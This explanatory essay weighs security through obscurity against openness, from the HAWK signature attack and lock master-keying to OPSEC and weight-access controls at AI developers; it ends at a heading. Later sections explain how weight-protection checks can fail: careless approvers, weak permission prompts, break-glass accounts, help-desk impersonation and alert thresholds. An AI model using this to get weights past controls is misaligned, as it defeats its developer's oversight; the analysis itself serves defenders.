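HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. An international team that included researchers at Leiden University designed it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The team entered it in a public competition run by NIST, which publishes every proposal so that anyone can attack it. HAWK survived two years of expert review and reached the third round.

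In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000 (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry until Mythos did. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

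Larger keys remain impractical to attack. But *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proved that the weakness affects every size of the scheme. HAWK's users would have to double their key size to get back the security they expected, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after the announcement. They had known about the attack for weeks, so the withdrawal was less hasty than it sounds.

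The confirmation was quick because anyone could run the attack and see whether it recovered a key. Subtler results are much harder to check, as the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out. In the same project, Mythos took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was right. An owner who receives many such reports may not be able to tell which matter.

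HAWK is good evidence that publication can work, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The published specification was the whole system, so nobody needed permission to test it. Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, so the designers could simply withdraw it. Experts had missed the flaw during two years of open review. The researcher who guided Mythos was not a lattice specialist, and could try only because all the necessary material was public.

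### Who examines a closed system

Hiding a design deters helpful reviewers as well as attackers, so its effect depends on which group it deters more. In-Uck Park of the University of Bristol and Sunoo Park, who also co-wrote *The Pitfalls*, built a mathematical model of this in *The False Allure*. In the model, good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit or sell them. Each hacker chooses between an open system, which costs nothing to examine, and a closed one, which costs an amount *k*. Besides publication, openness here can include a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, or an offer to pay them.

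Whoever finds a flaw first wins a reward. When several hackers examine the same system, the chance that hacker *i* is first is

w(sᵢ) / Σ w(sⱼ),

where w(s) is a weight that rises with a hacker's skill *s*, and the sum runs over everyone examining that system. Good and bad hackers have the same range of skills. The difference is that bad hackers gain more from a find. This seems realistic. Park and Park quote an anonymous hacker who now prefers to report flaws but who 10 or 15 years ago "would've taken every dollar I could get".

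A hacker prefers the closed system when the better chance of winning there is worth the cost:

V × (p_C − p_O) > k.

*V* is the hacker's reward, and p_C and p_O are the chances of winning in the closed and the open system. Suppose that *k*, the cost of getting into the closed system, is 10, and that *V* is 40 for a bad hacker and 15 for a good one. If the closed system is less crowded, so that moving there raises a hacker's chance of winning from 40 to 90 percent, the move is worth 20 to the bad hacker but only 7.5 to the good one. The bad hacker therefore moves, and the good one stays with the open system. Park and Park call this effect selection. The cost keeps out hackers with little to gain, who are mostly the helpful ones.

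In the simplest version there are two hackers and two systems. Park and Park prove that a flaw in the closed system is more likely to be found first by a bad hacker than a flaw in the open system is, provided that the bad hacker's reward, *V*, is at least 2*k*. If both hackers stayed with the open system, the less skilled one would win less than half the time, so a bad hacker in that position would expect less than *V*/2. Moving to the empty closed system would bring a certain win worth *V* − *k*, which is the better choice whenever *V* is at least 2*k*. With a smaller reward, both hackers may ignore the closed system, in which case hiding the design works.

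This first result only compares cases in which somebody finds a flaw. The main theorem drops that restriction and allows for a random number of hackers and many systems that differ in value and in the cost of examining them. Hackers' rewards vary, but bad hackers tend to have larger ones, especially at the top of the range. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a good hacker is more likely to find the flaw first in any open system than in any closed one, and a bad hacker is more likely to find it first in any closed system than in any open one. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no hacker would gain by choosing differently.

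They also estimated how many hackers are enough when there is one system of each kind and one hacker in five is bad. Between 6 and 9 are enough if good hackers' rewards average half those of bad ones and skill makes little difference. If the rewards are nearly equal, skill matters a lot and the closed system is expensive to examine, the number rises to 4,303. These are cautious upper bounds, so the true numbers are probably lower.

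The theorem supports the security profession's traditional view, but Park and Park had no data to test it. They count a system as more secure if a good hacker finds the flaw first, but they don't model the repair. Their proof requires that at least a small fraction of the good hackers can examine an open system without effort. If examining a system takes everyone some effort and the number of hackers is very large, only strongly motivated people examine either kind of system, and the difference between the two can disappear. Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer in practice, at least when the effort is small.

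### Too few examiners

A company's own arrangements may not attract enough hackers for the theorem to apply. If an average of *n* people examine a system, and they turn up independently, the chance that nobody examines it is about e⁻ⁿ. That chance is 0.7 percent when *n* is 5 and 61 percent when *n* is 0.5. A widely used program can easily attract five examiners, but one company's badge system probably can't.

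The next table uses invented figures to show how much this matters. In this example, publishing a design brings five times as many examiners as hiding it, and hiding it raises the share of bad hackers among them from 20 to 60 percent. All examiners are equally skilled, and each would find the flaw if nobody else found it first. In the last two rows, only the bad hackers remain because the law keeps the good ones out.

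| System | Expected examiners | Good hacker finds the flaw first | Bad hacker finds the flaw first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular program, open | 5 | 79% | 20% |
| Popular program, closed | 1 | 25% | 38% |
| One company, open | 0.5 | 31% | 8% |
| One company, closed | 0.1 | 4% | 6% |
| One company, open, no lawful testers | 0.1 | 0% | 10% |
| One company, closed, no lawful testers | 0.06 | 0% | 6% |

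Hiding the popular program nearly doubles the chance that a malicious hacker finds the flaw first. For the company, hiding lowers that chance slightly, because usually nobody looks at all. On these figures, many companies would still do better to publish, since they would accept two more percentage points of risk for a much better chance of a friendly report. Without lawful testers, however, publishing adds risk with no benefit.

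The last case is the most realistic for offices, staff and internal networks. An outsider can't lawfully climb the fence to see whether the guards notice, or trick an employee into resetting a password, unless the company agrees. If the company publishes its visitor rules, readers may spot a mistake, such as a rule that lets people approve their own guests, but they can't find out whether the receptionist follows the rules. Publishing a description may therefore not be enough to get the security tested.

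A company can encourage outside review by hiring people to try to break in, by promising not to sue those who stay within agreed limits, or by showing auditors the details in confidence. Its own staff also find faults with almost no extra effort while doing their jobs. An employee who notices that a fire door never locks only needs someone to report it to.

AI tools may increase the number of examiners for anything that can be studied on a screen, as they did for HAWK, but testing a company's doors still requires the company's permission.

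### A flaw that the trade already knew

In 2002 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T's research laboratories, applied codebreaking methods to mechanical locks. In a master-keyed building, each door has its own key and a master key opens them all. Blaze warned in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) that anyone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make the master key. Each trial of the lock revealed a little more about the master key. The attack took fewer than fifty trials, a few blank keys and a metal file, and it left no evidence.

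At first, Blaze described the method only to the lock trade, the police and security specialists. He went public in January 2003 because there were signs that the details were already circulating underground. In his essay *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), he describes the angry letters that locksmiths then sent him. Most said both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was far too dangerous to publish, and a few added that it couldn't work.

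The method does seem to be old, as claimed. In *Master Key Copying Revealed*, Robert Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, said it was more than a hundred years old and that trade courses taught it. He recalled working out a hotel's master key from four or five other keys with colleagues at a locksmiths' convention. Blaze had heard that the industry had known of the weakness for over half a century without warning its customers. Meanwhile, locksmiths used the method to replace lost master keys.

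People had therefore found the flaw many times, but it still went unrepaired. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-keyed system. Some lock designs resisted the attack, but few customers bought them, and Blaze blamed this on customers' ignorance of the risk. He compared the trade's attitude with a story about the physicist Richard Feynman, who showed army officials at Los Alamos how easily he could open their safes. They responded with a memo telling staff to keep him away from the safes.

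Some critics had more serious objections. Len Sassaman (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, reported a common view in the trade that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. Bram Cohen (2003), replying to Blaze's essay, asked whether he had looked into what better locks cost to make, or how often burglars used each method of breaking in. If thieves mostly force the door, an expensive lock may be a waste of money and some customers would have reason to keep their old ones, but that hardly justifies not telling them about the weakness.

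Once customers knew, they had cheaper options than replacing every lock in the building. They could keep keys in a locked cabinet instead of using a master key, or give each floor its own master key so that one copy would open fewer doors. Owners who did nothing were probably worse off, because more people now knew how to make a master key. A company's faults are usually more like these locks than like HAWK, because they are in equipment that people already depend on and repairs take months.

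### Publishing a design and publishing a flaw

An owner can publish a system's design and still keep quiet, for a while, about a flaw in it. The classic complaint about obscurity is largely about hiding flaws. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, a short paper for the body that sets the internet's technical standards, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued that hiding a flaw makes repair less likely and attack more likely. Hackers gain status by sharing what they find, so knowledge of flaws spreads quickly among them. When security professionals keep a flaw to themselves, other defenders can't look for a solution.

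Steven Bellovin had seen this in his own work on break-ins through the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. He and Randy Bush wrote that attackers can know about such a problem long before most defenders do, and they thought the secrecy had probably delayed a cryptographic remedy. They still supported giving the manufacturer a short warning before going public. One example and an appeal to experience do not prove much, but the history of master-keyed locks fits their argument well.

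Hall, Mundahl and Park make a similar case and add that a demonstration often persuades people when a warning has not. Researchers had long doubted that removing names from a data set made it anonymous. Companies and agencies took the doubts seriously only after others had identified individuals in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. By then the owners could not take back the data they had published. Like Bellovin and Bush, the three favour telling the owner first and the public later.

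In a much larger case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading AI developers, announced in December 2026 that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They still defended the research, arguing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

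Anthropic had published its attack on HAWK in full, with code, because nobody was using HAWK. The newer weaknesses were in systems that people depend on, so the two companies withheld them while owners moved to newer standards. The companies planned to move their own systems by mid-2027. A target date matters because withholding a flaw protects people only until somebody else finds it. The lock trade set no such date and kept its secret for decades. Others also now know from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find.

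A day earlier, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) had argued against slowing such research. She accepted that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but thought the research itself should continue, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI were defending their own research, so none of them is neutral. Their argument is still sound, because if rivals can make the same discovery, a pause would deprive defenders of knowledge that attackers could still gain.

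An organization can likewise publish its general rules for granting access and invite criticism without announcing every fault it has yet to repair.

### Where AI differs

Hall, Mundahl and Park wanted AI developers to learn from the security profession, but listed several practices that do not carry over easily. A program's design is usually separate from the private data it handles, whereas an AI model's behaviour depends on its training data. Reviewers who see only the design may therefore miss a great deal, but publishing the data may expose the people in it. Deciding whom to tell about a flaw is also harder. If a model reveals memorized data, the person who discovers this might owe a warning to the developer, the data's owner or the people the data describes, and their interests may conflict.

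The researcher Sam Marks has suggested that biosecurity might be a better comparison for AI than computer security, mainly because flaws in AI, like those in biosecurity, are hard to fix. Publishing a flaw early makes much less sense if no fix is coming.

The most important difference for an organization concerns metrics, the scores developers use to train and judge a model. Once people know which score counts, they can aim at the score instead of what it was supposed to measure. Hall, Mundahl and Park knew of no good parallel in security research, where a sound mechanism should work just as well after publication. But alarm thresholds have the same weakness, since an employee who knows that copying ten gigabytes triggers an alert can copy nine.

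## What attackers gain from knowing the design

Someone who knows a company's defences can plan a theft, rehearse it, pick the weakest way in and stay below the threshold that triggers an alarm.

Suppose a building has five entrances, and an intruder's chances of getting through them are 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60 percent. An intruder who picks at random succeeds 21 percent of the time, and one who knows the building succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the chance were 21 percent at every entrance, knowing the building would not help. A company with equally strong defences throughout therefore loses less when its layout leaks.

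A burglar who knows which lock is on the door can buy the same one and practise at home. Without that knowledge, the burglar has to learn on site, where a mistake may set off an alarm. This is why the military practitioners in Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote wanted to keep designs secret. How long secrecy protects a site depends largely on how many mistakes an intruder can make without being caught.

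### Swire's covered pit

Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University and formerly the Clinton administration's chief privacy adviser, published a model to show when each group is right.

Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001, early draft) gives the example of a pit covered by leaves. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may well fall in. One who escapes won't fall in again and may tell friends where it is. The owner can then make that knowledge useless by filling in the pit and digging another.

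In Swire's model, the value of hiding a defence depends on:

- how well it works against someone who has never met it
- how many attacks follow
- how much attackers learn from each attack
- how freely they share what they learn
- how quickly the defender changes the defence.

Together, these factors determine how closely each attack resembles a first attack. Swire called this the "uniqueness" of the defence, according to the Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which summarizes his 2004 article.

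Attacking software can be a hobby, unlike storming a walled city, which risks many lives on each attempt. Swire imagined a program with twelve routes a hacker could take, eleven of which freeze the program for good. A hacker with only one copy would be foolish to try, but one with a dozen copies will find the safe route after six or seven tries on average and can then post it online.

Hidden cameras are an exception, because an intruder who walks past one learns nothing about it. Swire therefore thought openness suited firewalls and packaged software but not intrusion alarms or other surveillance. The owner can still reveal a hidden camera by acting on what it shows. When British intelligence deciphered a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States, it made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government so that Germany would keep using its codes.

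In 2004 Swire also considered how much disclosure helps other defenders. The table illustrates his four cases with examples from an AI company.

| | Disclosure helps defenders a lot | Disclosure helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: the design of a standard encryption program | Public domain: the office's street address |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: a new fault in equipment that many companies use | Military: tonight's guard rota |

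Disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them and nobody can reach them privately or order them to make repairs. A company can email its own guards, so most of its site details fall under the military case. Companies also hide things from competitors, a motive Swire examined in a 2006 follow-up, according to the Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. When an AI developer refuses to describe its systems, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the reason is security or competition.

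Some security specialists disliked the model. Aitel (2004), who worked at the security company Immunity, rejected the comparison with physical security on a mailing list where Swire had announced the article. He pointed out that people notice when someone steals their chair but may not know whether someone hacked them today. He also objected that a hacker can run a program as many times as an attack requires. Swire answered that hackers don't always have continuous access, for instance when the program runs on someone else's system. Aitel replied that Swire was using "attack" for two separate activities, studying a program and breaking into somebody's network. Researchers generally do the first on their own machines, as often as they like.

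Each man's answer fits part of a company's defences. A thief can practise on the same make of badge reader the company uses, but not on the company's guards.

In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) liked Swire's article but thought it was harder to estimate how much attackers learn than Swire allowed. Swire agreed that this was often hard. A defender who underestimates how much attackers learn will trust a secret for too long. Swire's model ranks each factor only as high or low, so it can settle only clear cases.

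### One attempt or several

Suppose that a hidden control stops 60 percent of attempts by people who don't know about it, while an attacker who does know succeeds 90 percent of the time. Against a single attempt, secrecy holds the chance of success to 40 percent. If an attacker who fails learns how the control works and tries again, the chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 94 percent.

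An attacker who knew the design from the start would have a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. Secrecy therefore lowers the attacker's chance of success by 50 percentage points over one attempt, but by only 5 over two.

This assumes that a failure teaches the attacker everything and that a second attempt is always possible. Let *L* be the chance that a failure reveals the control, and *d* the chance that it ends the operation because the defender notices. The attacker's chance of success within two attempts is then

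0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − d) × (0.4 + 0.5L).

The last bracket is the success rate of the second attempt, which ranges from 40 percent for an attacker who has learned nothing to 90 percent for one who has learned everything.

| Situation | Design hidden at first | Design known from the start | Gain from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Two attempts, failure teaches nothing | 64% | 99% | 35 points |
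| Two attempts, failure teaches everything | 94% | 99% | 5 points |
| Same, but 20% of failures end the operation | 83% | 97% | 14 points |
| Same, but 80% of failures end the operation | 51% | 92% | 41 points |

A defender who replaces the control between attempts with an equally good hidden one also holds the attacker to 64 percent, because what the attacker learned about the old control no longer applies.

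When several companies use the same control, attackers can gain by sharing what they learn about its design. If ten companies each face one attempt by a different attacker, and the attackers share nothing, four attempts succeed on average. If the first attacker learns the design and tells the other nine, the average rises to 8.5. There is evidence of this effect for software flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that became fully public with flaws whose finders disclosed them in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully public flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more targets.

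### Theft from an AI developer

Breaking into an AI developer's network probably resembles the 20 percent row. The intruder may be on another continent, a failed attempt can look like routine traffic, and a blocked intruder can return from another address. Hiding the design helps a little, but the company should plan for an intruder who already knows it.

Some hidden details hardly slow an intruder. In *Obscurity is the only security*, an opinion piece that mostly favours hiding things, Jonathan Wilkins considers moving a server's remote login service to a random port, one of about 65,000 numbered channels for network traffic. An attacker then has to send some 33,000 extra probes per server on average, but at the speed Wilkins gives for scanning the whole internet, finding the service on a hundred such servers would take less than a second. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a Princeton University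 blog post on Swire's article, likewise stresses that secrecy does little good where probing takes little effort.

Recruiting an employee is closer to the 80 percent row. A recruiter whose target refuses has revealed what they are after and perhaps who they work for, and a single report to the security team may expose employees already recruited. Recruiters therefore can't safely learn by trial and error, so the company benefits from hiding which employees have access and how it watches them. But this assumes that staff report such approaches. If most of them are too embarrassed or frightened to do so, the 20 percent row fits better, and the gain from secrecy falls from 41 points to 14.

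Even a network intruder may get only one try at the last step. Swire's example is an attacker who has to knock out several control centres of a power grid at once. Probing one centre doesn't show how the whole grid will respond, and the attacker can't rehearse the full attack. Similarly, an intruder might guess passwords for months but have only one chance to move a file as large as a set of model weights past every alarm.

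Hiding alarms is therefore more useful than hiding entrances. Wilkins suggests an alarm that goes off when anyone types a common command for listing who is logged in. Intruders who set it off will know about the alarm next time, but by then the company is watching for them.

A company can also avoid telling intruders how it detected them. A post on the security blog Shostack + Friends (2013) sets out the case for keeping quiet about detected intrusions. Intruders who hear nothing can't be sure which machines they still control, and may go on using one that the defender is watching. If they learn that they failed, they will probably try again. But keeping quiet also leaves other companies without a warning.

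### Operations security

The military has its own method for deciding what to hide, called operations security or OPSEC, which began in the Vietnam War. By the summer of 1966, American bombing was doing less damage than expected, and commanders suspected that the enemy knew about raids in advance. They doubted that the enemy could read their best ciphers or had enough spies to learn of every operation. A team code-named Purple Dragon therefore went through the operations step by step from the enemy's point of view, according to NSA's *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), an official history.

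Civil aviation was one likely source of warning about the B-52 raids. A bomber due to cross from one air traffic control zone to another had to file a flight plan, and the next zone's controllers then broadcast its altitude, route and times to their neighbours. In December 1966 two North Vietnamese radio stations warned of 34 percent of B-52 raids, on average eight and a half hours ahead. By April 1967, after the Americans had changed their procedures, the stations warned of 5 percent, on average less than half an hour ahead. The comparison covers only two months and only the stations that the NSA had identified.

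The team could do less about the fighter-bomber raids on North Vietnam, because enemy radar could detect the approaching aircraft. The team considered changing how the refuelling aircraft communicated, but decided that this would complicate refuelling without giving the enemy much less warning.

In 1988 President Reagan made OPSEC national policy, in a directive that, according to the military news service DVIDS, set out the five steps still in use:

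1. Identify the information that would do harm in an adversary's hands.
2. Work out who the adversaries are and how they collect information.
3. Study how the operation really runs, to find what gives the information away.
4. Weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it.
5. Apply the countermeasures that are worth having.

The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's *The National OPSEC Program* (1990) compares this to using a light timer and having someone collect your newspapers while you are on holiday. The clues, called indicators, are usually unclassified, and adversaries can find them most easily in support work such as budgeting, logistics and maintenance.

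OPSEC's main claim is that facts that seem harmless on their own can add up. Suppose a thief wants to know which of an AI company's 1,500 employees can approve a copy of the model weights. A job advertisement shows that they belong to one of 15 equal teams, which leaves 100 people. A conference talk reveals that only senior staff, one in five, can give approval, which leaves 20. If a photograph of a whiteboard then rules out nine in ten of those, two people remain. Hiding any one of these facts would help, but a company can't easily tell in advance which ones a thief already has.

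A bombing raid's target and time are much like a cryptographic key. They change with every raid, they are worthless once the bombs have fallen, and a leak endangers only one raid. But a routine American procedure revealed each new target and time to the enemy. Purple Dragon stopped some of these leaks, which fits Kerckhoffs's principle because it helped keep the key secret.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define operations security (OPSEC) around the clues that adversaries can piece together "in time to be useful", and they say that denying an enemy all information is seldom realistic. Their manual quotes Machiavelli's story about the Roman general Marcus Crassus, who had to keep the timing of his army's move secret only until the trumpet sounded. When a man asked him when the army would move, Crassus asked whether the man thought he would be the only one not to hear the trumpet.

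OPSEC also covers military capabilities, which last much longer than a plan. Methods of hiding things can outlast a plan too, and the Joint Chiefs tell planners to decide in advance how the hiding will end, so that future enemies can't work out how to defeat those methods. But most of the successes in the NSA's history concern plans that soon expired. An AI company could use OPSEC to protect the date on which it moves its weights to a new data centre, but OPSEC is much less suited to hiding the data centre's layout for ten years.

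### Pavlovic's game

Pavlovic (2011), a computer scientist, offered a more ambitious defence of obscurity in *Gaming security by obscurity*. He objected that security researchers let the attacker study the system freely but give the defender no chance to study the attacker, and he asked whether a defender who also learns could do better.

In Pavlovic's game, two players hold territories on a flat map, with borders of equal length and forces of equal strength. The attacker tries to shrink the defender's territory. Each player can see the other's next move at any point on a straight line between two places in his own territory. If the defender stays in a compact circle, he sees very little, and an attacker who surrounds him can see where he is weakest. If he lets the attacker push in, he has territory on both sides of the attacker and can see the attacker's next move. Pavlovic concluded that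 a defender who does this wins in the long run if he starts with enough territory.

The equivalent for a company is to watch for intruders after they get in. An attacker outside needs only one way in, so the defender has to guard them all, but once the attacker is inside, the defender needs to find only one trace. If an intruder leaves 20 traces and has a 90 percent chance of hiding each one, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 stay hidden is about 12 percent. An intruder who knew where the company was watching would go elsewhere, so the defender benefits when intruders don't know.

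Pavlovic also proposed "one-way programming", which means writing systems so that an attack is very hard to work out even from the full code. He measured this difficulty by the "logical distance" from a system *S* to an attack *A*, which is the time needed to turn the code of *S* into the code of *A* using one of the shortest programs that can do so. A system is logically secure if the distance to every attack on it is large. He gave the example of a cipher that could be broken only by someone who had proved that P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science that carries a million-dollar prize. He joked that such a cipher could safely protect a million-dollar bank account, because a thief would leave behind a proof worth much more.

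None of this shows that a real company gains by hiding its design. Pavlovic called his game a toy model and admitted that its attacker takes every bait, which a careful spy would not. He said one-way programming would be powerful "if achieved". No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the logical distance for an ordinary system. Despite the paper's title, Pavlovic assumed that attackers can read the code, because he thought reverse engineering (taking a finished program apart to see how it works) was too effective to keep code secret. He hoped to obscure the attack instead, and a system that did this would satisfy Kerckhoffs's second requirement.

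### How AI changes the cost

Many flaws have been safe in practice because exploiting them took too much work. Allodi, Massacci and Williams tested this idea on two million attack signatures in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*. Developing a working attack takes a lot of effort up front, so criminals who attack on a mass scale tend to use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and are slow to adopt new ones.

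AI tools are reducing that effort, as the attack on HAWK showed. In Pavlovic's terms, the attack was hard to derive from the design, but an AI tool found it in days with little more than a hint. HAWK's specification was public, however, so the case is strong evidence that AI helps find flaws in a known design, but only indirect evidence that it helps discover a hidden one.

Attackers have to discover a hidden design through reconnaissance and reverse engineering, which consist largely of patient reading. AI tools should make both much easier, whether the material is machine code or years of job advertisements and conference slides. Attackers also learn from repairs. Swire pointed out that a manufacturer can hardly tell millions of customers how to fix a flaw without hackers finding out what it was. An attacker can compare a program before and after the repair to see what changed, and the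 faster a machine can do this, the less time customers have to install the repair.

This reduces the value of secrecy. In the example of the hidden control that stops 60 percent of uninformed attempts, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.5*r*, where *r* is the attacker's chance of discovering the control beforehand. If better tools raise *r* from 10 to 60 percent, the attacker's chance of success rises from 45 to 70 percent, and the gain from secrecy falls from 45 percentage points to 20.

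AI tools help attackers much less with facts that leave no trace outside the building, such as a guard rota on a whiteboard. Probing a live network can still set off an alarm, however easy probing becomes. Hidden alarms and short-lived plans should therefore keep their value better than hidden designs, although companies may have to change their plans more often.

The fall in the cost of studying a target probably matters most for defences against criminals. A leading state could always afford to have a team of experts spend months studying one AI developer, but a criminal group usually could not. If studying a company costs $60,000 and the group expects to gain $20,000, it will look for another target, but it has a reason to start if the cost falls to $5,000.

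## Access controls at AI developers

Access control determines who may read, copy or change what on a computer. It is the part of an organization's security most like a cipher, because it combines cryptographic keys with rules that many people have to know. Kerckhoffs's principle should therefore work here if it works anywhere outside cryptography.

California now requires AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by outsiders or insiders, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

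### One request for the weights

In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), any employee who needs the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report adds that only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights, and that privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.

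Suppose the imaginary company with 1,500 staff follows similar rules, and an engineer there has to copy the weights to a new group of machines. The engineer logs in with a hardware token, a small device with a private key that never leaves it. The server sends a fresh random number, the token signs it together with the address of the site that asked for it, and the server checks the signature. An eavesdropper gains nothing by recording the exchange, because the number will be different next time. A fake login page fails too, because the token signs the fake page's address instead of the real one.

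The server then checks the laptop's own key and rejects any machine the company did not issue. Next, a program checks whether the engineer's role allows the request. If it does, a colleague reads the engineer's reason and approves the request with a second token. The server then issues a credential, a short signed message authorizing the engineer to read one file for the next hour. A separate machine records who asked, who approved and why.

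| Step | Key | System |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Private key in the engineer's token | The signing method, and the rule that everyone uses a token |
| Device check | Private key in the laptop | The conditions a laptop must meet |
| Policy lookup | None | Roles and what each may do |
| Second approval | Private key in the colleague's token | The two-person rule, and the list of who may approve |
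| Time-limited credential | The credential, and the server's signing key | The format and the one-hour limit |
| Log entry | Key that protects the log from tampering | What the log records and who reads it |

Someone who had read the whole right-hand column would still need a token, a company laptop and a colleague's consent to open the file. The company can cancel a lost token in minutes, and a stolen credential stops working within the hour. The weak point in the middle column is the server's signing key. Whoever steals it can create their own credentials without anyone's consent, so requiring a second approval protects the file only while that key is secure.

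### Two-party authorization

A two-party rule still requires two people even if everyone knows about it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied the May 2025 report, describes the rule as an established practice at other security-conscious organizations, so a competent thief would expect it anyway.

Suppose that 40 employees can both request and approve access, and that an attacker has a 1 percent chance each year of taking over any one of their accounts, independently of the others. If one account is enough to get the weights, the attacker's chance is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 percent. If it takes two, the chance is

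1 − 0.99⁴⁰ − 40 × 0.01 × 0.99³⁹ = 6 percent.

With only 10 such employees it falls to 0.4 percent. None of these figures depends on keeping the rule secret.

They do depend on the second person paying attention. If approvers grant half of the requests that come from a stolen account, the 6 percent rises to about 20 percent. Some evidence suggests that people do this. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, usually prompts its user for approval before running an unfamiliar command. In the February report, Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command is harmless and users stop being careful. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and get more thought, but a company that handles dozens a day could have the same problem.

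The rule also assumes that the two people are independent. An engineer whose manager asks for approval may not feel free to refuse, and the chief executive can put pressure on almost anyone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic now recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including the CEO. He doubts the policy will get Anthropic to do everything it recommends to others. A partial remedy is to require an approver from a different part of the company, whom the requester can't promote or dismiss.

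Anthropic says openly that its ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop a "sophisticated insider", which it defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic (2026) dates this wording to May 2025 in its log of changes to its safety policy. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The two-party rule may still stop a dishonest engineer, but Anthropic promises only that the rule makes a single stolen account less useful.

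### Exceptions, emergencies and lost tokens

Few companies apply such a procedure to every request. Some automated jobs read the weights all day, and someone needs a way in when the approval server is broken. These exceptions are part of the system, since they are slow to change and several people know about them, but an attacker who learns of them gains almost as much as from stealing a key.

A standing exception is an account that can read the weights at any time without approval. If an engineer needs the weights for one hour on 20 occasions a year, access granted only when needed is live for 20 hours, while a standing account has access for 8,760 hours, more than 400 times as long. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic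 cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. OpenAI reported the same month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had reduced standing privileges in its research environment.

Emergency access is harder to remove. Companies often keep a "break-glass" account that skips the usual checks, in case those checks fail. An attacker who knows this can try to cause the emergency, such as by knocking out the approval server and waiting for tired staff to use the account. The company can protect the account with measures that work even if the attacker knows about them. It can make the account more like a key by giving it a long random password, storing the two halves with different people, and changing it after every use. It can also have every login trigger an alarm that nobody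 can silence.

When a caller reports a lost token, the help desk has to verify the caller's identity. It often relies on facts such as an employee number or a manager's name, which are poor secrets by any of the five tests. If an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating the token and a 5 percent chance of fooling the help desk, the attacker's overall chance of getting in is about 5 percent, and a better token would barely reduce it. A better procedure would require a manager to confirm the request face to face. It would also cancel the old token at once and block any request for model weights from that account for two days. An impostor who has read the procedure would still have to persuade the manager, and the real employee would notice that their own token had stopped working.

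Attackers can also bypass the procedure altogether. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a platform to get an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, the model that found the attack on HAWK. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, which is how quickly a good key can be replaced, but for weeks it had not known that the key needed replacing.

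### The list of approvers

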